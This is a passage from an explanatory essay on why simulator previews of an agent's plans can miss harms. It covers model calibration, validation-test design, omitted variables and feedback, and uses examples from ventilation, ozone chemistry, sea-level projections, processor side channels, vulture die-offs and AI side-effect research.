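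The modeller can test this hypothesis. The model with the random c fits the data well. The credibility never falls below about 0.4 for the mass of 1, and the model fits the data for the mass of 2 similarly well. When the modeller calibrates again using only the data for the mass of 2, the standard deviation of c falls from about 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis predicts. Oliver and colleagues accept the model on this basis, and its prediction for the mass of 5 gives reasonable probability to the true maximum velocity.

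The measurements are the same in the second and third versions, but the modeller who is allowed to extrapolate has learned that the damper gets warm, and the other has not. A preview showing only the predicted velocity and its range would look the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to ask what the engineers think causes the misfit.

The success is weaker evidence. The trend in the damping coefficient c is based on two masses, and the maximum velocity depends little on the damper because the mass reaches it during the first swing. For a mass of 5 and k = 3, the constant-damping equation gives a maximum velocity of 2.66 if c is 0.8 and 2.57 if c is 1, the value for a cold damper. Ignoring the damper's warming would therefore change the answer by less than 4%.

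### What the checks can miss

Before accepting a prediction, Oliver and colleagues ask whether the quantity of interest depends on anything that has been neither calibrated nor tested against the data. If it depends strongly on the rate of a poorly understood chemical reaction, and no measured quantity does, the prediction rests on an untested guess. Strong dependence on the speed of light is not a problem, because physicists already know its value from other evidence.

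The engineer can ask this only about things in the simulator. Oliver and colleagues call the remaining difficulty the problem of "unknown unknowns". If the quantity of interest is sensitive to a phenomenon that nobody has recognised, and the measured quantities are not, the modeller cannot detect that anything is missing or that the measurements were insufficient.

Suppose the mass slides on a rail that bends and starts to rub under any mass above 3. The runs with masses of 1 and 2 would come out exactly as before, so the credibility would be just as high and the spread of c would shrink by the same amount. Every check would pass, yet the predicted velocity for the mass of 5 would be too high. The best protection is a test on the system of interest itself, or on something close to it. Oliver and colleagues value such a test because it may reveal phenomena that nobody anticipated. However,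 a preview is supposed to come before anyone tries the plan on the real system.

A badly chosen validation test can miss even a known weakness in a simulator. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) describes a simulator that predicts how high a ball will rise when launched straight up. It assumes that air friction grows in proportion to speed, which badly underestimates the friction on a fast ball. The goal is to predict the height reached by a 50 g ball, 1 cm across, launched at 100 m/s, but the laboratory can only launch balls of 1 kg or more. An engineer might reasonably test a 2.5 kg ball, 5 cm across, at 20 m/s, because this matches the Reynolds number, a standard measure of how air flows around an object. The simulator passes this test, with an error almost certainly below half a metre,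 but its error for the small, fast ball is between 80 and 110 m. Air friction hardly affects the heavy ball, so the test barely checked the simulator's friction assumption.

Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues calculate how strongly the predicted height responds to each input, then choose the laboratory launch whose pattern of responses is most similar to that of the real one. In this case the method selects a 1 kg ball, 10 cm across, launched at about 100 m/s. The simulator's prediction for that launch is off by 280 to 310 m, so it correctly fails the test. In a second example, the best place to release a test pollutant into a river changed when the quantity of interest moved from one stretch of the river to another, so a test that suits one decision may not suit the next. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee a correct verdict. One limit is that the calculation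 uses the simulator under test. That simulator included air friction, though it described it badly. A phenomenon missing from the simulator altogether could not have influenced the choice of test.

### Internal and external discrepancy

*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides discrepancy into internal and external parts. Internal discrepancy is the part an engineer can assess by experimenting on the simulator. External discrepancy is everything else, including processes the builders knowingly left out, the limits of their understanding, and experiments they had no time to run.

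In an internal experiment, an engineer relaxes a simplification in the simulator and records how much the output changes. The engineer might let a constant vary over time, split a group that the simulator treats as uniform, add a little random noise to the state at each step, use a finer numerical grid, or change the starting conditions. They run the simulator many times with such changes and calculate the average shift in the output and its spread. The aim is to learn how much the simplifications matter while still using the simple simulator.

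Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard model of cyclic predator and prey populations. The simulator starts with 2,000 prey and 800 predators and keeps the birth, death and hunting rates constant. They varied the two starting numbers with a standard deviation of 40, let the rates change slightly with the seasons, and ran the simulator 200 times with both changes. The starting numbers caused most of the uncertainty early on, and the seasonal changes caused most of it at some later times.

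These runs also link a measured output to an unmeasured one because, as with the embedded error term, the same changes inside the simulator affect both. Changing the starting numbers or the rates alters both the first population peak and the second, so the runs show how errors in the two are related. Goldstein and colleagues could therefore use the observed first peak to correct the forecast of the second, which moved closer to the true value and became less uncertain.

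The experiments cover only the quantities someone chose to vary, and only over the range they chose. In this demonstration the "real" populations came from a more elaborate program that started with 1,910 prey and 710 predators. Both numbers were 90 below the simulator's, more than twice the standard deviation that Goldstein and colleagues had chosen. The forecast still held, but in a real application nobody would know that the range was too narrow. They set the external discrepancy at 2% of the output, which they call a nominal value, and no experiment on the simulator could have given them a better one.

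Their more careful treatment of external discrepancy uses a "reified model", an imagined better simulator, with improved science and more accurate solutions, that stands between the existing simulator and reality. Nobody can run it, but an expert can describe how it would probably differ from the existing one. If the existing simulator's output roughly follows a straight line a + bx, the imagined simulator's output would follow a* + b*x, where a* and b* are uncertain numbers centred on a and b.

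The uncertain slope matters for plans that go far from known conditions. The method shows where uncertainty should grow, but someone has to estimate how fast. In the meeting room, the simulator's heating power changes by 24 W for every litre per second of outdoor air. Suppose the engineer believes that a better simulator could give a slope 5 W per L/s higher or lower. A plan to cut the airflow by 10 L/s then gets 50 W of extra uncertainty, and a plan to cut it by 100 L/s gets 500 W, whereas a fixed margin would treat the two plans alike. In the older building, the simulator was wrong by 1,000 W when the agent halved the airflow, so even the 500 W margin would have covered only half the error.

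Such judgements can be more specific. Goldstein and colleagues refer to earlier work on a possible shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, in which the statisticians added a notional extra ocean compartment to represent flows missing from the simulator. Goldstein and colleagues also argue that confounding between parameters and discrepancy does not affect their approach because they assess each source of uncertainty separately. That is true, but it relies on expert judgement to separate effects that the data could not.

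### Judging the error part by part

In some fields nobody ever measures the quantity of interest. Health economists predict a treatment's costs and health benefits over many years, and health services do not run the rejected alternative for comparison. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (*Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, 2012) therefore look for a way to judge model error without measurements of the output.

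The example is a programme in which doctors prescribe exercise to patients. The model multiplies the chances that a person takes up exercise, keeps it up, and then develops heart disease, stroke or diabetes, and attaches a cost and a loss of health to each disease. Its output is the net benefit per person, which values each extra year of life in full health at £20,000 and subtracts the extra cost. When only the parameters were treated as uncertain, the average net benefit was £247 (95% interval −£315 to £1,002), and the programme had a 77% probability of being worth its cost.

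An expert would find it hard to say how wrong the figure of £247 might be, so Strong and colleagues broke the model into small formulas and asked whether each would give the true output from the true inputs. The formula for net benefit passes because it is a definition. The formula that adds the cost of a stroke to the cost of diabetes does not, because a patient with both may cost more or less than the sum. They added 48 error terms, one for each formula that failed this test. They centred each term on zero and generally gave it a standard deviation of 5% of the value it corrects. The average stayed at £247, but the interval widened to −£886 to £1,444 and the probability fell to 66%.

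The error terms also show which formulas need more work. The most important were those for the proportion of people who end up in each state of health. Strong and colleagues found that this held when they halved or doubled the 5% for different groups of terms, in 81 combinations. When they rewrote that part of the model so that people gradually give up exercise over the years, the average net benefit dropped to £71 and the probability to 59%. The wider interval had correctly shown that the first answer was uncertain, but error terms centred on zero could not show that it was too optimistic.

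One of the 48 terms represents diseases that the model leaves out. Exercise could prevent some of them but could also cause injuries, so Strong and colleagues centred the term on zero and judged that the omitted effects were unlikely to exceed 10% of the health gain. Under that assumption, the term contributed almost nothing to the uncertainty in the result. Nothing in the method tests the 10% figure, and the term was included only because the method's designers, who knew something about exercise, thought of diseases that were not in the model.

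## Variables and processes a simulator leaves out

The equation in the meeting room simulator describes only heat. It has no term for carbon dioxide, not even an error term like the one for omitted diseases in the exercise model, so the simulator predicts nothing about air quality.

A seated person breathes out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second, and the fan has to carry it away. Once the concentration in the room has settled, it is

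c = c_out + n·g/q

where c_out is the concentration outdoors, about 420 parts per million (ppm), n is the number of people, g is the amount each person breathes out per second, and q is the airflow. With 20 people and 200 L/s, c is 920 ppm. If the agent halves the airflow to save heat, c rises to 1,420 ppm. That much carbon dioxide does little harm by itself, but it means that people are breathing more of each other's exhaled air, along with any germs in it. For the room in the first example, assuming the air stays well mixed, the preview of this plan would show an unchanged 21 °C and a drop in heating power from 4.8 to 2.4 kW.

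Carbon dioxide is an unrepresented variable here, meaning a feature of the world that the plan may change but that the simulator's state does not include. Carpet colour is also missing from the state, but it is not an unrepresented variable because no heating plan will change it. Omitting carbon dioxide matters only for some plans. If the agent lowers the thermostat and leaves the fan alone, the concentration stays at 920 ppm, and the omission makes no difference to the preview.

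### Omissions that need a different repair

A preview can fail to show a harm for several other reasons, each with its own remedy. One is that the simulator tracks the right variable but leaves out a process that affects it. Suppose the simulator ignores sunlight through the windows, which heats the meeting room by 1 kW on clear afternoons. The heater will then use 1 kW less than the preview shows. This is ordinary model-form uncertainty, and an engineer can find the error by comparing the predicted heating power with a heat meter's reading, then add sunlight to the equation. The same check can't reveal the missing carbon dioxide, because the simulator makes no carbon dioxide prediction to compare with a measurement.

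A simulator can also average a variable so coarsely that harm to a few people disappears. If 18 people sit in air at 19.4 °C and two sit beside a leaky window at 15.4 °C, the preview shows only the average, 19 °C, and the temperature at the window seats is unrepresented. This is more misleading than leaving out carbon dioxide because the preview does show a temperature, so a manager who worries about cold occupants will think the simulator accounts for them. The engineer has to divide the room into zones, or at least tell the manager that the figure is an average.

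Sometimes the simulator calculates a harmful result but the screen doesn't show it. Suppose the agent plans to switch off the heater overnight, and the simulator finds that the room will fall to 3 °C, which would kill the tropical plants on the windowsill. If the screen shows only the energy used and the temperature during meetings, the manager won't see the overnight low. The engineer can fix this by adding the overnight low to the screen, without changing the simulator.

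Or the screen may show the 3 °C, but the reviewer is a program that checks only whether the daytime temperature is within a permitted range. The program will approve the plan, and the fix is to add another rule.

The simulator's state does not include the plants, but anyone who knows what cold does to them can infer the harm from the temperature. People can therefore use a preview to identify a harm that has no variable of its own, as long as the harm follows from a variable the simulator tracks. A manager who knows about ventilation could also work out that the air would become stale from the fan speed and the number of people in the plan, but the preview would have contributed nothing to that conclusion.

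The same omission can fall into different categories for different harms. If people open a window when the air is stale, the simulator's prediction of heating power is wrong because it lacks that process, and it predicts nothing about air quality because it has no variable for it.

### Feedback

Suppose that after the agent slows the fan, the occupants find the air stuffy and open a window, which lets in another 60 L/s of outdoor air. At 24 W per litre per second, the heater needs another 1.44 kW. This is an example of feedback, the influence of an unrepresented variable on variables the simulator represents. In an otherwise identical room whose windows don't open, the heater wouldn't need this extra power.

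| Room with the slow fan | Heating power | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 2.4 kW | not calculated |
| Occupants open a window | 3.84 kW | 1,045 ppm |
| Windows do not open | 2.4 kW | 1,420 ppm |

The preview is exactly right about the heating in the sealed room, where the air is worse. An engineer who compared it with the heat meter would find an error only in the room with the open window.

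To put this more generally, let s stand for the variables that the simulator tracks, w for the unrepresented ones, and a for the action the plan takes at each step. The real world then evolves as

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, wₜ, aₜ)

wₜ₊₁ = G(sₜ, wₜ, aₜ)

The simulator predicts the next values of the tracked variables s from s and the action a alone. An omitted variable w feeds back on s if F, the real dynamics of s, depends on w. Without feedback, the tracked variables take the same values whatever happens to w, so an engineer cannot learn anything about w by measuring them. This is the core of the argument that a preview cannot reveal harm outside its state. For the same reason, an omitted variable can enter the discrepancy in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation only through feedback.

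Even with feedback, the omission may go unnoticed. The engineer who finds the extra 1.44 kW may decide that the walls lose more heat than expected and raise H from 100 to 172 W/K. The calibrated simulator then predicts 3.84 kW, which matches the meter, and it continues to match in milder and colder weather as long as the open window lets in the same amount of air. The error shows up only when the people who make the air stale are away and the window is shut. On a Saturday under those conditions, the calibrated simulator predicts 5.84 kW, but the heat meter reads 4.4 kW.

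Other variation can hide weak feedback. Suppose wind and sunshine make the heat meter's readings vary by about 0.5 kW from day to day. An extra 1.44 kW would be noticeable within a few days. If only one person opens a small vent that lets in 5 L/s, the extra heat is 0.12 kW, and the engineer would need about 70 days of readings to be reasonably sure of it.

Feedback also comes too late for the plan that causes it. The heat meter cannot register the open window until someone has slowed the fan, so the manager who approves the first such plan gets no warning. If the harm from that plan is tolerable, feedback can improve the preview of the next plan, or of the same plan in another building.

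### Ozone and sea level

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys ozone. Before 1985, models of this process included only reactions between gases. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999) explains why these models predicted little damage. In these reactions, much of the chlorine is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. The damage is greatest at an altitude of about 40 km, but most of the ozone lies between about 10 and 30 km. Scientists therefore expected total ozone to fall by a few percent at some time in the twenty-first century and had no reason to expect the worst losses over Antarctica.

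In 1985 Farman and colleagues reported a far larger loss at Halley, a British research station in Antarctica. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, give the scale. Ozone in the Octobers of 1980 to 1984 was about 30% lower than in the springs of 1957 to 1973. They showed that reactions between gases could not explain this and proposed that the two chlorine compounds react with each other on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, which form in extreme cold:

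HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

This turns the chlorine into a form that sunlight easily splits, releasing atoms that attack ozone, so the loss comes in spring, when the sun returns. The clouds were already known. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described one in his diary in 1911, and scientists published satellite observations of them in 1982.

The models predicted ozone but omitted the particle surfaces, which had a strong feedback on it. Scientists at Halley had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, so their data could have revealed the error. Even so, the decline had been under way for about ten years when Farman and colleagues reported it.

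An earlier sign of the missing process came from measurements of nitrogen dioxide. In 1978 and 1979 the atmospheric scientist John Noxon reported that the amount of the gas falls steeply towards the poles, a feature that became known as the Noxon cliff. The models could not explain it, and a World Meteorological Organization assessment listed it as an open problem. The same cloud chemistry causes the cliff, and Solomon thinks scientists could arguably have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood it. For several years, then, they had evidence that the models lacked something but did not know that the missing process threatened the ozone layer.

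Scientists could not identify the cause of the ozone loss from the loss alone, either. Some proposed that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others that an active sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides. Solomon describes how measurements of other gases ruled out both explanations. Long-lived gases such as nitrous oxide showed that the air over Antarctica was sinking, and nitrogen oxides there were unusually scarce. Without those measurements, a modeller could have added the wrong process and still reproduced the decline in ozone.

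The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, knowingly left a process out of its sea-level projections and said so. IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would be 0.18 to 0.59 m higher in the 2090s than in 1980–1999, from the bottom of the range for the lowest emissions to the top of the range for the highest. This range covered the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers, and snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. But some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently started to flow faster into the sea, and no model could predict whether they would speed up further. The IPCC assumed that the recent speed-up would keep raising the sea at the same rate, adding about 3.5 cm over 110 years.

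The IPCC also calculated that the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 m, depending on the scenario, if this contribution grew in step with global warming. It could not say how likely this was, so it gave a 5 to 95% interval for the spread of its models and a separate illustration for the process they lacked.

The table in the summary for policymakers was headed "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Some journalists ignored the heading and compared the top of the new range with the top of an older one. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, had to correct their claims that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 cm to 59 cm, and in some cases to 43 cm. A reviewer reading a simulation preview is in much the same position as those journalists, so it matters where the preview mentions an omission and whether the number above it looks complete.

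The sea-level models also gave weak evidence of a possible problem. Between 1961 and 2003 the sea rose by 1.8 ± 0.5 mm a year, which was 0.7 ± 0.7 mm a year more than the sum of the contributions that scientists could estimate separately. The IPCC concluded that its projections might be too low. However, the gap was no larger than its uncertainty, and it did not point to the ice sheets in particular. For 1993 to 2003, simulated and observed sea levels agreed reasonably well.

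A total can look right while one of its parts is wrong. In 2025 two researchers at Tulane University compared the IPCC's sea-level projection from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements. *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (Plaisance, 2025), published by the university, describes the projection as remarkably accurate. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the sea rose by 9 cm, against a most likely projected value of 8 cm, but the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by 2 cm. The rest of the projection must therefore have been about 1 cm too high, which hid half of the error. To find out whether the model handled ice sheets properly, a reviewer would have had to check them separately.

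*Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group ICCI of a paper in a Royal Society journal, says that ice-sheet models still do not adequately represent some processes and that governments may have to plan for at least 1 m of sea-level rise this century.

### Processors and vultures

In the ozone and sea-level cases, the omitted process changed a quantity that the models predicted. In computer security, a model can instead omit the quantity through which a secret leaks. To prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets, people usually model the processor as the contents of its memory and registers, the small stores in which it does its calculations. The proof shows that the memory and registers program B can read stay the same whatever secret program A holds. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published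 a proof of this kind in 2013 and stated that it did not cover leaks through timing.

Real processors also have a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from the fastest part of the cache takes a few processor cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. Engineers design the cache to change how long a program takes but not what it calculates. The cache's contents are therefore an unrepresented variable that, by design, does not affect the values in memory and registers, so repeating a test that compares calculated results with the model's will not reveal the omission.

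Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks disclosed in January 2018, read secrets through this variable. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the memory and registers look as if nothing had happened. But the data it fetched stays in the cache. In a typical attack, the attacker gets the processor to fetch a secret byte during a wrong guess and use it to choose one of 256 places in memory, one for each value a byte can have. The attacker then times a read from each place, and the fast one gives the value of the byte.

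The cache can affect the registers through the clock, because the attacker's program stores the times it has measured. The usual model doesn't specify how long a read takes, so no measured time could contradict it. The proofs were still correct about the model after January 2018. Cryptographers had been using cache timing to recover encryption keys since the mid-2000s, so specialists knew about the omission, but few had realised how much speculative execution would let an attacker read.

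Drug approval tests, like simulators, cover a limited set of outcomes. Tests of whether a painkiller is safe for cattle and people do not include the birds that eat dead cattle. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) dates the widespread use of the painkiller diclofenac on Indian livestock to 1994, after a patent expired and cheap generic versions appeared. The drug harmed neither people nor cattle, but vultures that ate carcasses containing traces of it developed kidney failure and died within weeks. India may have had more than 50 million vultures, and their number fell by over 95% within a few years. Nobody had anticipated this, and scientists did not identify the cause until 2004.

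A vulture's death has no effect on the treated cow, so further tests on cattle would not have revealed the danger. The effect on people took longer. A group of vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. Without them, carcasses rotted in fields or ended up in rivers, and fed dogs and rats, which spread diseases such as rabies. Frank and Sudarshan compared death rates before and after 1994 in districts whose habitat had suited the affected vultures and in districts where it had not. Rates in the vulture districts rose by an average of 4.7% relative to the others. This amounts to about 104,000 additional deaths a year in a population of 430 million, a loss they value at $69.4 billion a year.

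The estimate assumes that death rates in the two groups of districts would have moved in parallel if the vultures had survived. The rates did move in parallel from 1988 to 1993, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. The official records miss about half of all deaths, so Frank and Sudarshan rely on relative changes rather than totals. They expect their comparison to understate the effect, because the districts less suitable for vultures also lost some.

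Drug regulators do care about human health, so the vultures did have feedback on a represented variable. But the feedback took years, passed through carcasses, dogs and polluted water, and harmed people who had never taken the drug. A test that ended after a few months would have shown no feedback. Whether a test detects feedback from an omitted variable therefore depends on how long it runs and whom it measures. It took a statistical comparison published 30 years after farmers started using the drug to find the effect on human deaths.

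The first evidence of the vulture decline came in 1996, when observers in Keoladeo National Park, outside Delhi, counted only half of the 353 nesting pairs recorded there in 1984. When they told colleagues, they learned that others had seen similar declines but had assumed each was peculiar to its site. No national count existed from before the collapse, so Frank and Sudarshan had to infer from habitat maps where the birds had lived. If nobody measures an unrepresented variable before a plan goes ahead, it may be hard to tell afterwards how much the plan changed it.

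### Side effects and incomplete models

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions beyond the intended one. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, attribute such effects to incomplete models. The agent's model covers the parts of the environment that matter for its task, but its actions also affect other parts. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time will drive fast through a puddle and splash nearby pedestrians if its model does not represent splashing as undesirable.

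Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that simulators also leave things out, because people build them. One reason is that it is hard to list all the indirect effects of an action, which AI researchers call the ramification problem. Designers also omit things to keep the calculation manageable, and they may test a system in one setting and sell it in another. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, a problem its makers discovered only after they had sold it in Asia.

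Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency. Another property, exclusivity, is whether a side effect stops the agent from completing its task, which affects how likely people are to notice it. In Boston, self-driving cars instructed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of gulls that would not move. Because the cars were stuck, engineers noticed the problem and taught them to edge forward until the birds flew away. A car that splashes pedestrians still arrives on time, so engineers are less likely to notice. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider side effects that don't prevent the agent from completing its task hard to identify at design time, and most of the research they survey concerns them.

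They also distinguish between observing an effect and recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall without knowing that anyone minds, just as a preview may display a value for which the reviewer has no rule. This robot only needs to learn that scratches are bad, whereas one that cannot detect scratches would first need a new sensor or variable.

Their example of a robot pushing a box over a rug shows the problem with the state written out. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, place the robot on a grid of 15 by 15 squares and have it bring a box to a goal as quickly as possible. The robot's state is

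⟨x, y, b⟩

where x and y give its position, and b records whether it is pushing the box. Every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over the rug makes the rug dirty, which the researchers count as a penalty of 5, but the robot knows nothing about the penalty or the rug.

Suppose the shortest route takes 10 moves and crosses the rug, and a route around it takes 14. The robot chooses the 10-move route because its planner looks for the shortest plan and its model does not contain the rug. A preview computed from the same state would list 10 positions and a delivery time of 10, exactly as it would if the floor were bare.

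Several methods for preventing side effects need the state to include the thing at risk. One of them, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for every state that its actions make unreachable, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. If the state records whether a vase is intact, breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the agent is penalized. The robot that has dirtied the rug can still reach every combination of x, y and b, so it receives no penalty. Another method lets the agent ask a person which features of the environment it may alter, but the agent can only ask about features in its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that such methods rely heavily on how faithfully the agent's state represents the environment.

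Human corrections do not fully solve the problem either. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's experiments, a person watched the robot and disapproved of harmful actions, which the robot then avoided. When the robot did not generalise from these corrections, it caused as much damage as before, because it often replaced a forbidden move with another just as bad. Generalising reduced the damage. Even so, ⟨x, y, b⟩ does not record where the rug lies, so a rule such as "do not push the box through this square" becomes wrong as soon as someone moves the rug.

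Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore leave the robot's model alone and change the room. The robot gives a person a few sample routes, and the person picks from 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet, removing it, or blocking access to it. In the experiments, the person needed at most five sample routes to choose a change that prevented the damage. They also prove that the robot's plan stays the same if a change affects only features the plan does not depend on. Covering the rug is such a change. The rug has no influence on anything in the robot's state, which is why the person can protect it without disturbing the robot's work, and also why that work gave no sign of the damage.

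These experiments show how to deal with a side effect that someone already knows about. The simulated user has a map that includes the rug and a penalty for dirtying it, so the method doesn't cover discovering the side effect, which was the missing step in the vulture case. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that research in this field relies on toy problems, and they have set up a public collection of real incidents to which anyone can contribute. Robot designers can learn from it to consider things like rugs and puddles, but it contains only side effects that somebody has already noticed.

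## The argument that a preview cannot reveal harm outside its state

When the agent halved the airflow in the room with sealed windows, the preview was exactly right about the heating and contained nothing about the air. A better heat meter or a better equation for the walls would not have helped. The same can happen with any simulator, for the following reason:

1. A preview depends on the plan only through the course of events that the simulator calculates.
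2. Two plans can have the same simulated course of events and yet do different amounts of harm.
3. Their previews are then identical, so no reading of the preview, however careful, tells a reviewer which plan does more harm.

The first premise follows from what a preview is, since the screen shows only values the simulator has calculated or something derived from them. (The premise fits less neatly when a language model writes its forecast in prose, because the model has no fixed list of variables.) The second premise is a claim about the world that someone has to check for each simulator and each kind of harm. It is false for the tropical plants on the windowsill, because two plans that produce the same temperatures kill the same plants.

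Let ω stand for everything that happens after a plan goes ahead, whether or not the simulator tracks it. Let φ(ω) be the part that the simulator tracks, and let h(ω) be the harm. The second premise is that there are two courses of events, ω₁ and ω₂, with

φ(ω₁) = φ(ω₂) but h(ω₁) ≠ h(ω₂)

If no two values of ω have the same tracked part φ(ω) but different harm h(ω), then h(ω) = f(φ(ω)) for some function f. Anyone who knows f can then work out the harm from an accurate preview. The argument applies even if the simulator calculates φ(ω) without error, so improving its parameters or equations does not answer it.

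### Two heating plans with the same preview

The meeting room in the first example needs 4.8 kW to warm 200 L/s of outdoor air, or 24 W per litre per second. Suppose the agent has two ways to reduce this. Plan A keeps the fan at 200 L/s and adds a heat exchanger, which passes 60% of the heat in the outgoing air to the incoming air. The heater supplies the other 40%, or 1.92 kW. Plan B slows the fan to 80 L/s and recovers no heat, so the heater also supplies 1.92 kW.

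| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature in the preview | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Heating power in the preview | 1.92 kW | 1.92 kW |
| Outdoor air per person | 10 L/s | 4 L/s |
| Carbon dioxide, which the simulator omits | 920 ppm | 1,670 ppm |

The previews match in any weather, both during and after warm-up, because under both plans the ventilation removes 96 W for every kelvin of difference between indoors and outdoors. But plan A leaves the carbon dioxide at its usual 920 ppm, while plan B has only 80 L/s of ventilation to carry away the 0.1 L/s that 20 people breathe out, which adds 1,250 ppm to the outdoor level.

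Suppose the manager would refuse any plan that takes carbon dioxide above 1,000 ppm. With only the preview to go on, the manager has to treat A and B alike, and either approves the stuffy room in B or refuses the good heat exchanger in A. Choosing at random does not help, because if the manager approves with probability p, the chance of wrongly approving B is p and the chance of wrongly refusing A is 1 − p, which always add up to one.

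The argument holds even if the previews differ slightly. If plan B ran the fan at 82 L/s, its heating power would be 1.97 kW, and the manager could see that the two plans differ. But a manager who did not know how heating power relates to the air would learn nothing about the air from the extra 0.05 kW.

### How far off the best guess must be

A reviewer might accept that the preview does not settle the harm and use it to make the best possible guess. The best guess, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is the average harm over all the courses of events that share the simulated one. For any guess g that uses only the preview,

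E[(h − g)²] = E[Var(h | φ)] + E[(E[h | φ] − g)²]

where E is an average and Var(h | φ) is the variance of the harm among courses with the same φ. Choosing g well can bring the last term down to zero. The first term does not contain g, so it is a floor under the error of every guess.

If plans A and B are equally likely, no guess does better on average than 1,295 ppm, which is off by 375 ppm whichever plan the agent has proposed. This error does not depend on the quality of the simulator. More tests of the walls' heat loss would improve the heating forecast but leave the error at 375 ppm.

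The floor on the error depends on the odds. If nine out of ten plans with this preview are like A, the best guess drops to 995 ppm and the typical (root-mean-square) error to 225 ppm. But this average combines an error of 75 ppm for plan A with one of 675 ppm for plan B, so the guess is worse than before in the one case where the air is bad. The odds also have to come from outside the simulator, from someone who knows what sort of plans the agent tends to propose.

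### Harms that vary with a simulated variable

An obvious objection is that the world is not so badly arranged. Omitted harms often rise and fall with something the simulator does track, and in that case the preview carries information about them. Suppose the building has no heat exchangers, so that the agent can save ventilation heat only by slowing the fan. On a day when it is 1 °C outside and 20 people are in the room, the carbon dioxide level is then

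c = 420 + 2,400/P

in ppm, where P is the heating power for the incoming air in kilowatts. A manager who knew this formula could read the air quality off the heating power, although the simulator has no variable for it.

The objection is correct, and it limits the second premise. Under those conditions, plans with the same preview also have the same carbon dioxide level. But the formula holds only for certain plans and circumstances. When it is 11 °C outside, the fan can run at its full 200 L/s on only 2.4 kW, and the formula gives 1,420 ppm instead of the true 920 ppm. The manager can correct for the weather, which is on the screen. But the formula also fails for plans that use a heat exchanger, and the screen does not show this.

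An imperfect correlation between an omitted harm and a simulated variable helps predict the harm less than it may seem to. If the correlation is r, a linear estimate leaves √(1 − r²) of the harm's original standard deviation. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 87%, and even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 44%. Knowing the correlation also requires measurements of the harm and the simulated variable together, and anyone with those measurements could add the harm to the simulator.

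### What the reviewer knows besides the preview

Reviewers usually see the plan as well as the preview, and they know things that no simulator contains. A ventilation engineer who reads "fan at 80 L/s" in plan B will reject it within seconds. The argument does not apply to this engineer, who is using much more than the preview. It concerns only previews and does not show that review cannot work.

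A simulator calculates its preview from the plan, so it adds only arithmetic the reviewer could not do or data the reviewer does not have, such as the contents of the file that lists what "make clean" deletes. If the preview omits a harm, the reviewer has to do the arithmetic and find the data unaided. This is easy when the plan gives the fan speed, harder when it contains an instruction like "set damper 3 to 40%", and harder still when it runs to several hundred lines.

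A reviewer may also be unaware of the variables the simulator leaves out. Indian farmers gave diclofenac to their cattle openly, and nobody foresaw that it would poison the vultures that ate the carcasses.

A program acting as the reviewer can use only the information and rules its designers gave it. If it checks only the preview against permitted ranges, it is the kind of reviewer the argument describes. If the designers also give it the plan and a rule such as "refuse any airflow below 10 L/s per person", it will refuse plan B, but someone has to think of that rule first.

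### Adding the missing variable

Another answer is to put carbon dioxide into the simulator. One more equation does it:

V · dc/dt = n·g − q·(c − c_out)

V is the volume of the room, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the formula for the settled concentration. The preview now shows 920 ppm for plan A and 1,670 ppm for plan B, so the two plans no longer look alike.

Extending the model introduces new parameters that the engineer's heat measurements have not calibrated. The least certain is g, which depends on what people are doing. The extension is still worthwhile here. If the engineer knows g only to within 20%, the previews give 920 ± 100 ppm and 1,670 ± 250 ppm, which is enough to tell the plans apart before anyone buys a sensor. The plans can still be compared when a parameter is much less certain. Suppose the manager's main concern is colds, and nobody knows within a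 factor of ten how many germs a sick person breathes out. The number of infections is then uncertain by a similar factor, but people under plan B still breathe in 2.5 times as much of each other's air as under plan A.

The extra variable can do damage if it is given a wrong value. If an engineer mistakenly entered 0.002 L/s for g, the preview would show the manager 920 ppm for plan B, which is the figure for the good plan. A manager who sees an acceptable number will probably not wonder about the air, as they might have if the screen had shown nothing.

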